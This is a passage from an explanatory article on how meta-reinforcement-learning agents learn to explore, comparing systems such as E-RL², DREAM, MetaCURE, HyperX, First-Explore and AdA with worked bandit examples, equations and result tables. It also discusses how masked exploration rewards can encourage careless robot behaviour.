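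According to *MAME* (2019), MAML without the term learns to adapt quickly when it has relevant experience, but doesn't learn to gather that experience. *ES-MAML* (2019) reports that several research groups found the same flaw in the original implementation. An error in estimating the gradient can therefore leave a free episode largely unused, even though the objective itself rewards good exploration.

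Including the missing term doesn't always help, though. Beck and colleagues explain that omitting it biases the estimate, but including it adds noise that often outweighs the bias. The term multiplies a whole exploration record by a single later return, so it has the same difficulty as E-RL² with the ten cupboards. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later analysis by Rothfuss and colleagues, which found that E-MAML explored better than the original MAML but struggled to credit individual actions. Rothfuss and colleagues also developed a less noisy estimator, and agents trained with it learned to explore well.

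### Krazy World and the mazes

Stadie and colleagues tested all four methods in Krazy World, a grid of coloured tiles in which an agent has to work out the rules before it can do well. Each goal tile gives 1 point and doesn't end the episode, so an agent can collect several. Death tiles end the episode. Other tiles teleport the agent, make it slide, restore its energy or block its way until it finds a key. An agent that runs out of energy can't move. The colours and controls can change from one world to the next, and the agent sees only a 3 × 3 area around itself. A random agent scored about 0.05, a conventional agent trained for 5 million steps on each test world averaged 1.2, and the human baseline was 2.7.

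In each of 64 test worlds, the RL² and E-RL² agents had three episodes to explore, and the researchers measured their performance in the fourth and fifth. The MAML and E-MAML agents updated their weights once. E-RL² overtook E-MAML after about 14 million training steps and achieved the best final score. MAML eventually did about as well as E-MAML but took much longer, so E-MAML's extra term seems mainly to have sped up learning. RL² did comparatively badly, with very uneven results. The researchers saw that its agent would find one goal tile and then stop exploring.

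Comparing RL² with E-RL² comes close to testing the scoring rule directly, but the evaluation favours E-RL² because it counts only the last two episodes of the trial, while RL² was trained to maximize reward over all of them. Returning to a known goal without risking a death tile may have been a sensible policy under RL²'s objective.

The researchers also measured how much the agents found out about each world by counting the types of tile each agent visited, its deaths and the goals it reached. E-MAML checked the different tiles most thoroughly, while RL² tended to reach fewer goals.

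In a second set of experiments, the agents had to find a goal in a 20 × 20 maze, with a penalty for hitting walls. MAML typically learned only to avoid the walls. RL² and E-MAML occasionally solved a maze, and E-RL² solved many. Stadie and colleagues suspected that the recurrent networks had an advantage because solving mazes depends more on memory, so the results reflect the type of agent as well as the scoring.

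E-MAML's extra term was expected to encourage exploration because it values the early episodes only for what they contribute later, but "Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning" states that the validity of this interpretation "remains an open question". The paper's measures of exploration were heuristic. An agent may visit more types of tile because it has learned to investigate them, or just because it moves around more.

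### Why a free episode may not be enough

Liu and colleagues found tasks in which E-RL² did not learn to explore even though exploration was free. In one, an agent has a 20-step episode to explore a grid world, then must reach one of four goals in a scored episode. Four coloured buses each lead to a spot near a different goal, but their destinations vary between tasks, with 24 possible arrangements. The agent should spend the free episode finding out where the buses go. In a second version, it can get the same information from a map. E-RL² learned neither strategy. It walked to the goal in the scored episode and earned no more reward than the best agent that doesn't explore.

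Liu and colleagues attribute this to a chicken-and-egg problem. The agent can learn that exploring is useful only if it can already use the information it finds, but it can't learn to use that information until it has explored. For example, a robot gains nothing from finding ingredients if it doesn't know how to cook, and it can't learn to cook until it has found them.

They illustrated the problem with a minimal example. In the exploration episode, one action reveals the task and the others reveal nothing. In the scored episode, only one action gives a reward of 1, and the task determines which. At first, the agent doesn't know how to use what the informative action reveals, so that action leads to low reward and looks like a poor choice. The agent then takes it only by chance. With 8 actions and a random choice 10% of the time, for instance, that happens about once in 80 trials, so the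 agent gets very little practice at using the information.

An agent that can't use information at all gains nothing from free access to it, which is an extreme version of the problem that errors caused in the five-pull example.

### How DREAM trains exploration separately

DREAM avoids the problem by training the two skills separately. During training, every task has a unique label, such as a number for each kitchen in a robot factory.

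1. One policy learns to earn reward with the help of the label. It doesn't need to explore, because it can learn where everything is in each numbered kitchen.
2. At the same time, DREAM compresses the label into a short code, and penalizes it for carrying information that the policy doesn't need. The code might keep the location of the ingredients but drop the colour of the walls.
3. A second policy learns to explore. A decoder tries to guess the code from what this policy has seen so far, and the policy earns reward when the guess improves.
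4. In a new kitchen there is no useful label. The exploration policy looks around, the decoder produces a code from what it finds, and the first policy uses this code to cook.

In practice, the reward for each exploratory step is

$$r_t^{\text{exp}} = \lVert z - \hat z_{t-1}\rVert^2 - \lVert z - \hat z_t\rVert^2 - c,$$

where $z$ is the code, $\hat z_t$ is the decoder's guess after step $t$, and $c$ is a small penalty for taking another step. For example, if a step reduces the squared error from 4 to 1 and $c$ is 0.1, the policy earns 2.9. If the step reveals nothing relevant, it earns −0.1. The agent therefore gets credit at the moment it finds something out, and does not have to wait for the scored episode.

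DREAM explored all the useful buses, read the map when there was one, and achieved the best possible returns in both versions. It also ignored extra grey buses that never helped it reach a goal. When Liu and colleagues removed the compression step, the agent wasted its free episode on the grey buses and earned low returns.

In a cooking task, an agent had to find out which ingredients were in which fridges. DREAM earned close to the best possible return, including in an arrangement not seen in training, while E-RL² checked the fridges only some of the time and earned 3.8 times less. In a 3D environment, the agent had to walk around a barrier to read a sign showing which colour of object to collect. The correct object gave +1 and a wrong one −1. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The systems that learned exploration from later reward avoided all the objects and earned about 0.

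Liu and colleagues report returns 90% higher than those of earlier systems, but they designed or modified these tasks to require sophisticated exploration and averaged over only three training runs. DREAM also had the task labels during training, which E-RL² did not. The labels can't fully explain DREAM's advantage, because another system, IMPORT, had them too and still failed to explore the buses, the map or the sign.

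DREAM's exploration is poor evidence of instrumental information-seeking, for the same reason as MetaBFM's exploration mode. The exploration policy earns reward for gathering information whether or not that information is later used, although task reward helps determine which information goes into the code.

According to a Stanford AI Lab post, DREAM can also be used when reward counts in every episode. It ignores reward in the first episode to explore, then tries to make up the loss in later episodes, which the post says works surprisingly well. A graph of its returns would show low returns early and higher returns later, even though the later reward had not directly reinforced the exploratory actions.

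### MetaCURE's mixed reward

MetaCURE also pays its exploration policy for information, but it includes ordinary reward as well. The reward for each step is

$$r_t + \lambda\, r'_{\text{int}},$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, $r'_{\text{int}}$ is the reward for information, and λ sets the balance between them. To calculate the information reward, Zhang and colleagues train two models to predict what will happen after each action. One knows which task the agent is in, and the other knows only what the agent has seen so far. If the informed model predicts much better, the outcome reveals something about the task, and the exploration policy earns a high reward.

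This method avoids a problem with rewards for surprise, which can lead an agent to keep observing random noise because it is always surprising. Knowing the task doesn't help to predict noise, so the prediction errors with and without that knowledge cancel out. In a test with a noisy region, the informed model's average error there was 1.312, but late in training the average information reward was −0.006, and the agent no longer explored the region.

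MetaCURE's objective is the return in the last episode, so reward given up in earlier episodes doesn't count against it. But the exploration policy's own score includes task reward, plus information reward weighted by λ. Leaving aside effects on later steps, a step that gives up 0.2 points of task reward is worth taking only if it brings at least 0.2/λ more information reward. Whether exploration looks free can therefore depend on which policy's score is used.

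Zhang and colleagues tested MetaCURE on six simulated movement tasks and two robot-arm tasks, all with sparse rewards. It did much better than the earlier systems, including E-RL². In one task, a simulated walker had to find an unknown target speed. It tried the whole range of speeds in the first episode and reached the target in the second. Masking may have helped little in these tasks, since an agent that rarely finds any reward has few immediate rewards to distract it. Removing either of the two prediction errors from the information reward sharply reduced performance.

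### An information phase with nothing to lose

In the study by Dasgupta and colleagues, the agent loses no reward by exploring, even though every reward counts toward the score. The agent faces a network of five variables, one of them hidden, in which some variables raise or lower others. It has four steps to experiment, and in each it can set one visible variable to 5 and see what happens to the rest. In the final step, the quiz, the environment sets one variable to −5 and tells the agent which. The agent then picks a variable and receives its value as reward.

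The only reward in the information phase is a penalty of −10 for choosing a quiz action too early. Every legal experiment gives 0, so the results can't show an agent giving up immediate reward for a more informative experiment. Dasgupta and colleagues call all five steps one "episode", so credit passes between phases of a single episode, whereas in E-RL² it passes between episodes. At their discount factor of 0.93, the quiz reward counts for about 75% of its value at the first experiment. This weakens the training signal but doesn't favour one legal experiment over another.

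Nevertheless, the agents learned to choose useful experiments. They earned significantly more in the quiz than agents trained on randomly chosen experiments. Since the agents received no reward for information, the quiz reward must have trained them to choose better experiments. Later reward therefore trained the exploration, but no loss appeared in the results, which is the reverse of DREAM in a fully scored trial.

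The comparison shows that the agents learned a better way of collecting data than random choice, but not that they used the result of each experiment to plan the next. Without noise, an agent generally has to set each of the four visible variables once to work out the whole network. Four random choices cover all four variables only 9% of the time, so an agent that had only learned not to repeat itself would also have an advantage over random choice.

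### What stays costly in a free episode

The agent's time is still limited when the reward is masked. In Dasgupta and colleagues' task, the agent gets only four experiments, and repeating one uses up another of them. In the bus world, riding a grey bus leaves fewer of the 20 steps for riding useful buses. The agent then has less information to act on in the scored episodes. If the free episodes are too few to learn everything useful, the agent may have to keep exploring when reward counts. Beck and colleagues note that DREAM may do poorly when it can't explore enough in the free period.

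DREAM also explicitly penalizes each exploration step by $c$. Task reward in the exploration episode doesn't count, but each step has to reveal enough to justify the penalty.

An exploration episode can also end early. In Krazy World, an agent that steps on a death tile loses no counted reward, but it loses the rest of the episode. If that happened on step 4 of 20, it would lose 80% of its exploration time. Running out of energy has a similar effect because the agent can no longer reach anything new. Liu and colleagues' proof that DREAM can learn to explore optimally assumes that one sufficiently long episode is enough to discover everything relevant, which may not be true if a wrong move is irreversible. They note that additional exploration episodes can remove the need for this assumption.

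Stadie and colleagues expected an efficient agent to step on a death tile exactly once and avoid that type afterwards. In a simulation with several free episodes, that step does little harm and reveals which colour is dangerous. For a physical robot, the equivalent might be a fall or a kitchen fire. Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can repeatedly select unsafe actions, particularly in robotics, and *ES-MAML* raises a similar concern about robots whose tasks differ in their physical dynamics.

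Beck and colleagues remark that free exploration permits more risk-taking, which follows directly from the mask. Suppose a careful robot finds the pots in 90% of kitchens and breaks nothing, while a rougher robot finds them in 92% but breaks something in 10%. Finding the pots is worth 10 points in later episodes, and a breakage subtracts 5 points when it happens.

| | Careful search | Rough search |
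|---|---|---|
| Score if breakages don't count | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Score if breakages count | 9.0 | 8.7 |

With the mask, training favours the rough robot unless the damage carries over and spoils the scored episodes. The damage usually doesn't carry over in a simulator, because the environment resets. In a real kitchen, the owner still has a broken dish even if the training program recorded a zero.

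A designer could mask ordinary task reward during exploration but keep the penalties for damage. Dasgupta and colleagues' information phase works this way, since legal experiments carry no penalty but an illegal action still loses the agent 10 points. E-RL², as Stadie and colleagues define it, instead sets every exploration reward to zero, including penalties for damage.

Training in simulation prevents real damage while the robot learns, but it doesn't remove the incentive to search roughly. If the score never penalized breakages during exploration, the robot may well search a customer's kitchen just as roughly.

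## What do agents learn when every reward counts from the first step?

Some agents scored from the first step learn to give up reward for information, while others learn to avoid exploring altogether. Which one they learn depends largely on what happens early in training, before they can make good use of anything they find.

### An arm that reveals the best arm

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained agents with a method so similar to RL² that later papers call both RL². One of their tests is a bandit problem with eleven arms and five pulls. Among the first ten arms, one (the target) always pays 5 and the others always pay 1. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the target. For instance, a reward of 0.2 means arm 2 is the target. The target changes from task to task, but the informative arm is always the eleventh,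 so the outer loop can teach the agent to pull it.

On the first pull, each of the ten ordinary arms has an expected reward of 1.4, and the informative arm has an expected reward of 0.55. The agent therefore gives up 0.85 by pulling the informative arm. The trained agent did this once and then pulled the target four times. Its strategy has by far the highest expected total:

| Strategy | First pull | All five pulls, undiscounted |
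|---|---|---|
| Pull the informative arm, then the target | 0.55 | 20.55 |
| Try ordinary arms until the target turns up, then stay with it | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| Pull ordinary arms and ignore the results | 1.4 | 7.0 |

Wang and colleagues also ran Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. It searched the ordinary arms for the target because it never picks an arm already known to be inferior. UCB, another standard bandit algorithm, did worse.

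The agent received no reward for information itself, so only later rewards could have made the informative arm worth pulling. Training included a bonus for acting unpredictably, but the researchers reduced it to zero by the end. This is one of the field's clearest examples of an agent visibly giving up reward for information because the information leads to more reward later.

Exploring also risks little in this task. An agent that pulls the informative arm and then ignores what it learned can still earn 1.4 per pull by choosing ordinary arms at random, so it loses only the initial 0.85. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.8, exploring increases the total discounted reward even if the agent follows the clue on only 10% of its later pulls and chooses at random on the rest. An agent can reach that level early in training.

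### The view from the mountain

*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) presents a task in which the same kind of training fails. The agent starts at the bottom of a circle and has 100 steps to find a treasure somewhere on it. It gains 10 points for every step at the treasure and loses at least 5 points for every step elsewhere. A step on the mountain in the middle of the circle can lose the agent up to 5.5 points. The agent observes the treasure's coordinates only at the summit.

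The agent can either walk round the circle until it reaches the treasure or climb the mountain to see where the treasure is and go straight there. Based on the task's geometry, the climb adds only about 2 points in penalties but gets the agent to the treasure in just under 20 steps, compared with an average of just under 30 for the walk round the circle. Each step saved is worth 15 points.

RL² nevertheless learned to walk round the circle in all ten training runs. So did VariBAD, which, unlike RL², keeps an explicit belief about the task. One part of VariBAD compresses everything the agent has seen in the trial into a short list of numbers that represent this belief, including how uncertain it is. During training, another part has to predict rewards and movements from those numbers, which forces them to carry information about the task. The policy acts on both the current state and the belief.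 A third system, which was given the treasure's true position during training, also learned only to walk round the circle.

The small penalty for climbing can't be the whole explanation. An untrained agent that reaches the summit sees two new numbers but doesn't know they give a location. Until it learns to interpret them, remember them on the way down and head for the right place, climbing only loses points.

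Zintgraf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of exploration. Task-exploration is how a trained agent explores a new task, such as by climbing the mountain. Meta-exploration is the search during training for a good way to explore new tasks. RL² and VariBAD failed at meta-exploration because they did not try climbing often enough to learn how useful it could be.

The researchers' own system, HyperX, adds two bonuses to VariBAD during training, so that the reward at each step becomes

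$$r_t + \lambda_h\, r^{\text{hyper}}_t + \lambda_e\, r^{\text{error}}_t.$$

The agent receives the first bonus, $r^{\text{hyper}}$, for reaching unfamiliar combinations of state and belief. To measure familiarity, HyperX trains one network to copy the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The copy is inaccurate for combinations the agent has rarely visited, and the size of the error is the bonus. The second bonus, $r^{\text{error}}$, is high wherever VariBAD's predictions are still poor. The bonus weights $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_e$ shrink during training so that the finished agent maximizes ordinary reward alone.

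HyperX learned to climb in all ten runs. It first walked round the circle, then discovered the summit and stayed there to collect the bonus for poor predictions. Staying there lowered its ordinary reward, but it eventually learned to go from the summit to the treasure. It learned to climb in seven of ten runs with only the prediction bonus and in none with only the novelty bonus.

By the end of training, ordinary reward was enough to keep the agent climbing. But the agent could not discover this strategy without a reward for gathering information, so Wang and colleagues' bandit experiment is stronger evidence that later reward alone can produce such behaviour.

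Agents can also fail simply because they never come across any reward. In another test, a simulated cheetah had to work out whether to run forwards or backwards, and it earned no reward until it was far enough from its starting point. RL² and VariBAD had average returns of about −1, while HyperX had 820. The researchers then gave an agent the correct belief about the task at every step, so it had nothing to infer. It still scored −3 without the novelty bonus, but 824 with it. Without the bonus, the agent apparently didn't run far enough to find any reward.

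Agents scored from the first step can still perform well. On two simulated robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, VariBAD succeeded every time in its first episode. The reported success rates for MetaCURE, which maximizes only the last episode's return, were 46% and 25% after ten episodes. Zintgraf and colleagues remark that many standard benchmarks require little exploration, so an agent can do very well on them without sacrificing reward.

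### How training can suppress exploration

Norman and Clune identified a way for training to go wrong even when rewards are easy to find. It requires two conditions. Exploring has to give up immediate reward, and it has to pay off only if the agent then uses what it found reliably. Training can then fail in four steps:

1. The agent starts with random weights and can't reliably use what it finds.
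2. Trials in which it explores therefore earn less in total than trials in which it doesn't.
3. Training makes exploration less frequent.
4. The agent rarely has any findings to practise on, so it never learns to use them, and exploration never becomes worthwhile.

A task with these properties is deceptive, because early results suggest that the best strategy is a bad one.

In the five-pull bandit problem, exploring earns an average of 0.9 + 2q when every pull counts, where q is the probability that the agent acts correctly on its first result. Exploring loses its advantage once q falls to 0.8, or to 0.7 if the first pull is unscored.

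Now suppose that the agent explores in a fraction p of its trials. If every pull counts, its average total reward is

$$J = p\,(0.9 + 2q) + (1-p)\times 2.5.$$

Training adjusts both p and q to increase J. The effect of a small increase in each is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 2q - 1.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 2p.$$

As long as q is below 0.8, the expression on the left is negative and training reduces exploration. The expression on the right is positive, so training also makes the agent better at using what it finds, but this effect weakens as exploration becomes rarer. If q passes 0.8 while the agent still explores fairly often, training begins to favour exploration and the agent learns the better strategy. If p falls close to zero first, q almost stops improving and the agent remains stuck, rarely exploring. An untrained agent that picks an arm at random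 after its first pull starts with a q of 0.5, well below the threshold.

A longer trial helps less than one might expect. With n pulls, all of them scored, the threshold is

$$0.7 + \frac{0.4}{n-1}.$$

The threshold is 0.9 for three pulls, 0.8 for five and 0.704 for a hundred, but it never falls below 0.7. A longer trial makes the initial loss of 0.2 matter less, but it also gives the agent more chances to misuse its findings. An agent that does so averages only 0.15 on each later pull, when the safe arm would have given it 0.5. Because these losses come after the first pull, leaving that pull unscored lowers the threshold only a little. In Wang and colleagues' bandit, by contrast, an agent that ignored the clue did no worse on its later pulls than one that had never seen it.

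### First-Explore's two policies

Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The two share most of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and differ only in the final layer. Training in each task goes as follows:

1. The explore policy plays an episode.
2. The exploit policy receives the record of all exploration so far and plays one episode for as high a return as it can get.
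3. If that return beats every earlier exploit return in the task, training makes the explore policy more likely to repeat what it has just done. If the return at least equals the best so far, training makes the exploit policy more likely to repeat its own actions.
4. The explore policy plays another episode, which adds to the record, and the cycle repeats.

The explore policy learns only from rewards earned in later episodes, through cross-episode credit. The rewards it earns in its own episodes don't count toward its training, and unlike DREAM's explorer, it gets no reward for information.

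After training, a search sets the number of episodes the agent spends exploring. It tests different numbers on new tasks and picks the one with the highest average total reward, counting every episode. The agent then explores for that many episodes and exploits for the rest.

### Three deceptive tasks

Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with earlier systems on three families of tasks, with five training runs for each system.

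The first is a bandit problem with ten arms and 100 pulls, in which one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. For each new task, the average reward of every other arm is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and individual pulls vary around that average. An agent that explores gives up 0.5 per pull on average, but the best of the other nine arms usually has an average reward well over 1. In the non-deceptive version, the fixed arm gives 0, so trying another arm loses nothing on average.

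The second family, Dark Treasure Rooms, consists of 9 × 9 grids with eight objects in unknown places. The agent sees only its own coordinates, and it has ten episodes of nine steps each. It collects an object by moving onto it, and the object returns in the next episode. In the deceptive version, the objects are worth anything from −4 to 2 points. A newly found object is therefore worth −1 on average, and one in three is worth having, with an average value of 1. Finding an object and going back to it n times if it is good has an expected value of

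$$-1 + \frac{n}{3},$$

which is positive only if n is above 3. At most nine episodes remain after the first discovery, so the agent has to return successfully more than a third of the time. In the non-deceptive version all the objects are worth between 0 and 2 points, and walking into the unknown is profitable straight away.

The third task, Ray Maze, is visually more complex. The agent uses 15 distance readings to navigate a random maze with three goal locations. Each goal has a 30% chance of being worth 1 point and is otherwise worth −1, and the agent can't tell which by looking. Only the first goal it reaches in an episode counts. Visiting an unknown goal loses 0.4 points on average, but a good one is worth revisiting in the three remaining episodes. If failed attempts to return earn nothing, the first visit raises the expected total only if the agent can find its way back more than 44%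 of the time.

The average total rewards were:

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0.5 (deceptive) | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 (deceptive) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
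| Ray Maze (deceptive) | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the deceptive bandit problem, four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the fixed arm and earned exactly 50. The average was 56.1, so the fifth run must have earned about 80. First-Explore spent roughly its first ten pulls exploring, with rewards close to zero, and then switched abruptly to a near-best arm. It did slightly better than Thompson sampling, which earned 123.3. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of this comparison because neither did well even on the non-deceptive version.

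In the deceptive treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. First-Explore explored for two episodes, exploited for eight, and scored 2.0. The best expected score with only one episode of exploration is 1.78, even if the agent explores and exploits perfectly.

In Ray Maze, RL² and VariBAD turned on the spot and never touched a goal. Four of the five HyperX runs barely moved, and the fifth had modest success. The best possible policy would earn at most 0.64. It visits an unknown goal in the first episode and tries another in the second only if the first was bad. First-Explore can't adapt this way because it has to fix the number of exploration episodes in advance. An agent that always explores for one episode and then exploits for three can expect at most −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5. Fixing the number of exploration episodes accounts for most of the gap between First-Explore's 0.47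 and the ideal score.

Norman and Clune suggest that a later version could learn when to switch from exploring to exploiting. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes a similar method for bandits. Its exploration policy includes a stopping action, after which the agent commits to the arm that a second network predicts is best.

### Is deception the cause?

The best evidence that deception caused the failures comes from comparing each baseline's scores across versions of the same problem. In the bandit problem, cutting the fixed arm's reward from 0.5 to 0 raised RL²'s score from 56.1 to 117.9, even though the change only took reward away. A lack of memory or training can't easily explain this, because the network, the number of arms and the number of pulls were the same. The researchers also tuned RL²'s settings separately for each version. The obvious explanation is that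 the agent learned to settle for a decent safe option instead of looking for a better one.

Raw scores in the two versions of the treasure rooms aren't comparable, because the non-deceptive rooms contain much more reward. But the three baselines earned 65% to 86% as much as First-Explore in the non-deceptive rooms, and at most 10% as much in the deceptive ones. All three also moved around consistently in the non-deceptive rooms, while RL² and VariBAD hardly moved in the deceptive ones. Ray Maze has no non-deceptive version, so the agents' failure there could be partly due to the difficulty of navigating a maze.

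First-Explore's lead over the baselines is harder to interpret. It also won on both non-deceptive tasks, so deception can't explain all of its advantage. Besides treating early reward differently from RL², it has two policies, a different network and a training method based on imitating successful episodes. The experiments don't include an RL² agent with masked exploration rewards, which would have been a useful comparison. Stadie and colleagues' E-RL² is such an agent, but Norman and Clune discuss it only in an appendix. They object that it has to work out which exploratory episodes led to later success and that its designer has to fix the number of free episodes before training.

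The researchers also claim that the baselines fail however long they train. In the treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD learned to stay still almost immediately. HyperX's reward rose slowly towards zero, but only because it walked into fewer traps as its exploration bonus faded. When the researchers made its training ten times longer or shorter, the rise took proportionally more or less time and ended at the same reward. The evidence from the bandit problem is less complete, since RL² was still improving after 10 hours. The researchers extended its training to 40 hours, twice as long as First-Explore's.

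HyperX's failure here is surprising after its success on the mountain. A temporary bonus can keep an agent exploring only until the bonus fades. If the agent has learned to use what it finds by then, ordinary reward gives it a reason to continue, as happened on the mountain once HyperX could interpret the treasure's coordinates there. In the treasure rooms, HyperX mostly revisited places it had already explored and failed to exploit what it found, so it had no reason to keep moving once the bonus disappeared.

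The reliability threshold doesn't explain every result. Norman and Clune also tested milder versions of the treasure rooms. In the mildest, exploring increases total reward if the agent returns to a good object more than once in the nine remaining episodes, a threshold of about 11%. That is close to the 10% threshold in Wang and colleagues' bandit, where a similar agent learned the best strategy. Yet the baselines earned only 0.4 to 0.8 in this treasure room, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore. A likely reason is that the treasure-room skill is harder to learn. The agent has to remember where an object was and walk back to it without hitting any traps, whereas in the bandit it only has to match ten possible rewards to ten arms.

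### The dip in First-Explore's reward

First-Explore's cumulative reward in Ray Maze falls substantially before it rises. An agent that stayed still would have lost nothing in those early episodes, so the fall is a sacrifice. Later reward trained the behaviour that causes it, so the agent appears to have learned to accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

The explore policy did not learn this because its training ignored the reward it lost while exploring. Suppose that in the five-pull problem the uncertain arm took away a point in bad tasks instead of giving nothing. Exploring first would then earn an expected total of 2.2, less than the 2.5 from playing safe, so an ideal agent scored from the first step would not pull the uncertain arm. First-Explore's training would not discourage the explore policy from pulling it, because the pull would be just as informative. Total reward matters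 only in the search after training, which can schedule fewer exploration episodes when they lose a lot of reward. The search can't teach the explore policy to find the same information while losing less.

The reward First-Explore loses in its exploration episodes therefore doesn't count against it during training, but does lower its results. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to give up 0.85 points even though that loss counted against it throughout training.

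Norman and Clune point out that First-Explore could be unsafe because its explore policy ignores its own reward, so penalties for dangerous actions have little effect on it. In their example, a chef robot trying a new recipe in someone's home might make mistakes that endanger people or damage the kitchen. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's training, though they haven't tested this. They think an agent trained this way might adapt more safely than an ordinary RL agent, because it would start each new task having already learned to avoid dangerous actions.

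A second limitation is that the explore policy learns only from the next exploit episode, so it has no incentive to prepare for later exploration. Someone with four days to explore a plain, starting from the centre each morning, would do well to cover one quarter of it each day. Spiralling outwards from the centre covers as much new ground on the first day, but the explorer then has to cross familiar ground every morning. First-Explore's training gives both strategies the same credit for the first day.

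### Does AdA avoid costly exploration?

Deceptive tasks would matter less if agents trained on a large scale learned to handle them. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) introduced the best-known large system of this kind, AdA, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA is a transformer-based agent that learns from every reward in up to six episodes per task, in a 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In many of them, the agent has to discover hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make the one it needs. AdA improved with more episodes on over 80% of unfamiliar tasks, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it adapted about as quickly as human players.

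Norman and Clune suggest that AdA may struggle to give up reward, and they say its designers noted that it always maximized the return of the current episode. The AdA paper is more cautious. The agent receives the number of remaining episodes as an input, so it could in principle explore more when it has more time. But its first-episode scores were almost identical whether it had one episode in total or eight, so it showed no sign of sacrificing early reward when it had more time to benefit.

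The DeepMind team offer two explanations. One is a limitation of the training, which may have discouraged such sacrifices because every reward counted and the agent discounted later ones. The other is that this may simply be the best policy for these tasks. Two of the hand-designed tasks show how the second explanation could be true. In one, the object the agent needs is behind one of two large "doors" at opposite ends of the world, and the agent has time to reach only one door per episode. In the other, the agent can reach only one of three spheres before time runs out, and one of the three creates the goal object. In both tasks, guessing gives the agent its best chance of immediate reward and also tells it what to try next. The agent gets its information as a by-product, as it does in the version of the five-pull problem where the uncertain arm has the higher expected reward. The scores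 therefore can't show whether AdA would give up reward in a task that required it.

More recent work applies these ideas to language models. The agents in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) learned from several attempts at each task, exploring in early attempts and improving in later ones. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) scores its search agent on every episode by default, but has an option to set the rewards of some exploration episodes to zero, as in E-RL². The paper reports that this helped on ASearcher, a task that requires several rounds of searching.

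## Can an agent explore without credit for later rewards?

In Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit, training could credit the informative pull with the rewards that followed it. Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to require that credit, repeated tasks and a memory, and they tested each condition by removing it separately. Performance collapsed without repeated tasks or without memory, but the bandit agent seemed not to need the credit.

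### Removing one condition at a time

The agent plays a series of episodes in one task. After each episode there is a 1 in n chance that the task changes, so a trial lasts n episodes on average. In the bandit version, an episode is a single pull of one of three arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The other version is Frozen Lake, a small grid with a goal and several holes. An agent that reaches the goal on step t receives a reward of 1/t, so shorter routes give larger rewards.

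The agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, which the researchers retrained as a deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN predicts how much reward will follow each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Training moves each prediction towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $h'$ is the agent's history after the action, and $Q(h', a')$ is the predicted value of taking action $a'$ next. The discount $\gamma$ has one value within an episode and another, $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$, at the boundary between episodes. Setting $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$ to zero removes all credit for rewards in later episodes. In the bandit, every pull ends an episode, so the target is just $r$ and the network learns only to predict the next reward.

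All the training data came from random actions, so it contained plenty of exploration whatever the agent had learned, and the vicious circle of deceptive tasks couldn't start.

The scores below run from 0, the average for a random player, to 1, the score of a player that already knows the best actions. Except where marked in the table, trials lasted 30 episodes on average, the memory held 1,024 tokens (the units in which the model reads its record), and $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$ was 0.9.

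| Condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions present | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No cross-episode credit | "without appreciable reduction" | 0.408 |

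Frozen Lake needs more memory because its episodes are longer. Its agent lost about two fifths of its score without credit for rewards in later episodes, a difference well outside the margins of error. But it still received credit for later rewards within the same episode, so only the bandit tests exploration without any credit for later rewards.

Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions to acquire information, but they measure it mainly by total reward, so a score near 0 doesn't show that an agent has stopped exploring. With one pull per task, the arms change before the agent can use anything it finds, and no strategy can beat random choice on average. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, also scored about 0 in that condition (−0.066). An agent that forgets what it finds can't use it either. The collapses in score therefore show that information had stopped being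 useful to the agent.

High scores are ambiguous too. The researchers filled the agent's memory with random play before each test, but they don't make clear whether any of it came from the task under test. If it did, the agent started with information it hadn't had to gather. They also didn't measure how much immediate reward the agent gave up to take informative actions, so the scores can't show whether it gave up any.

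### Pseudo-Thompson sampling

To explain the bandit result, Rentschler and Roberts turn to Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. It works as follows:

1. For each arm, the player keeps a probability distribution over the possible payout rates.
2. Before each pull, the player draws one rate at random from each arm's distribution.
3. The player pulls the arm with the highest draw.
4. The player updates that arm's distribution with the result.

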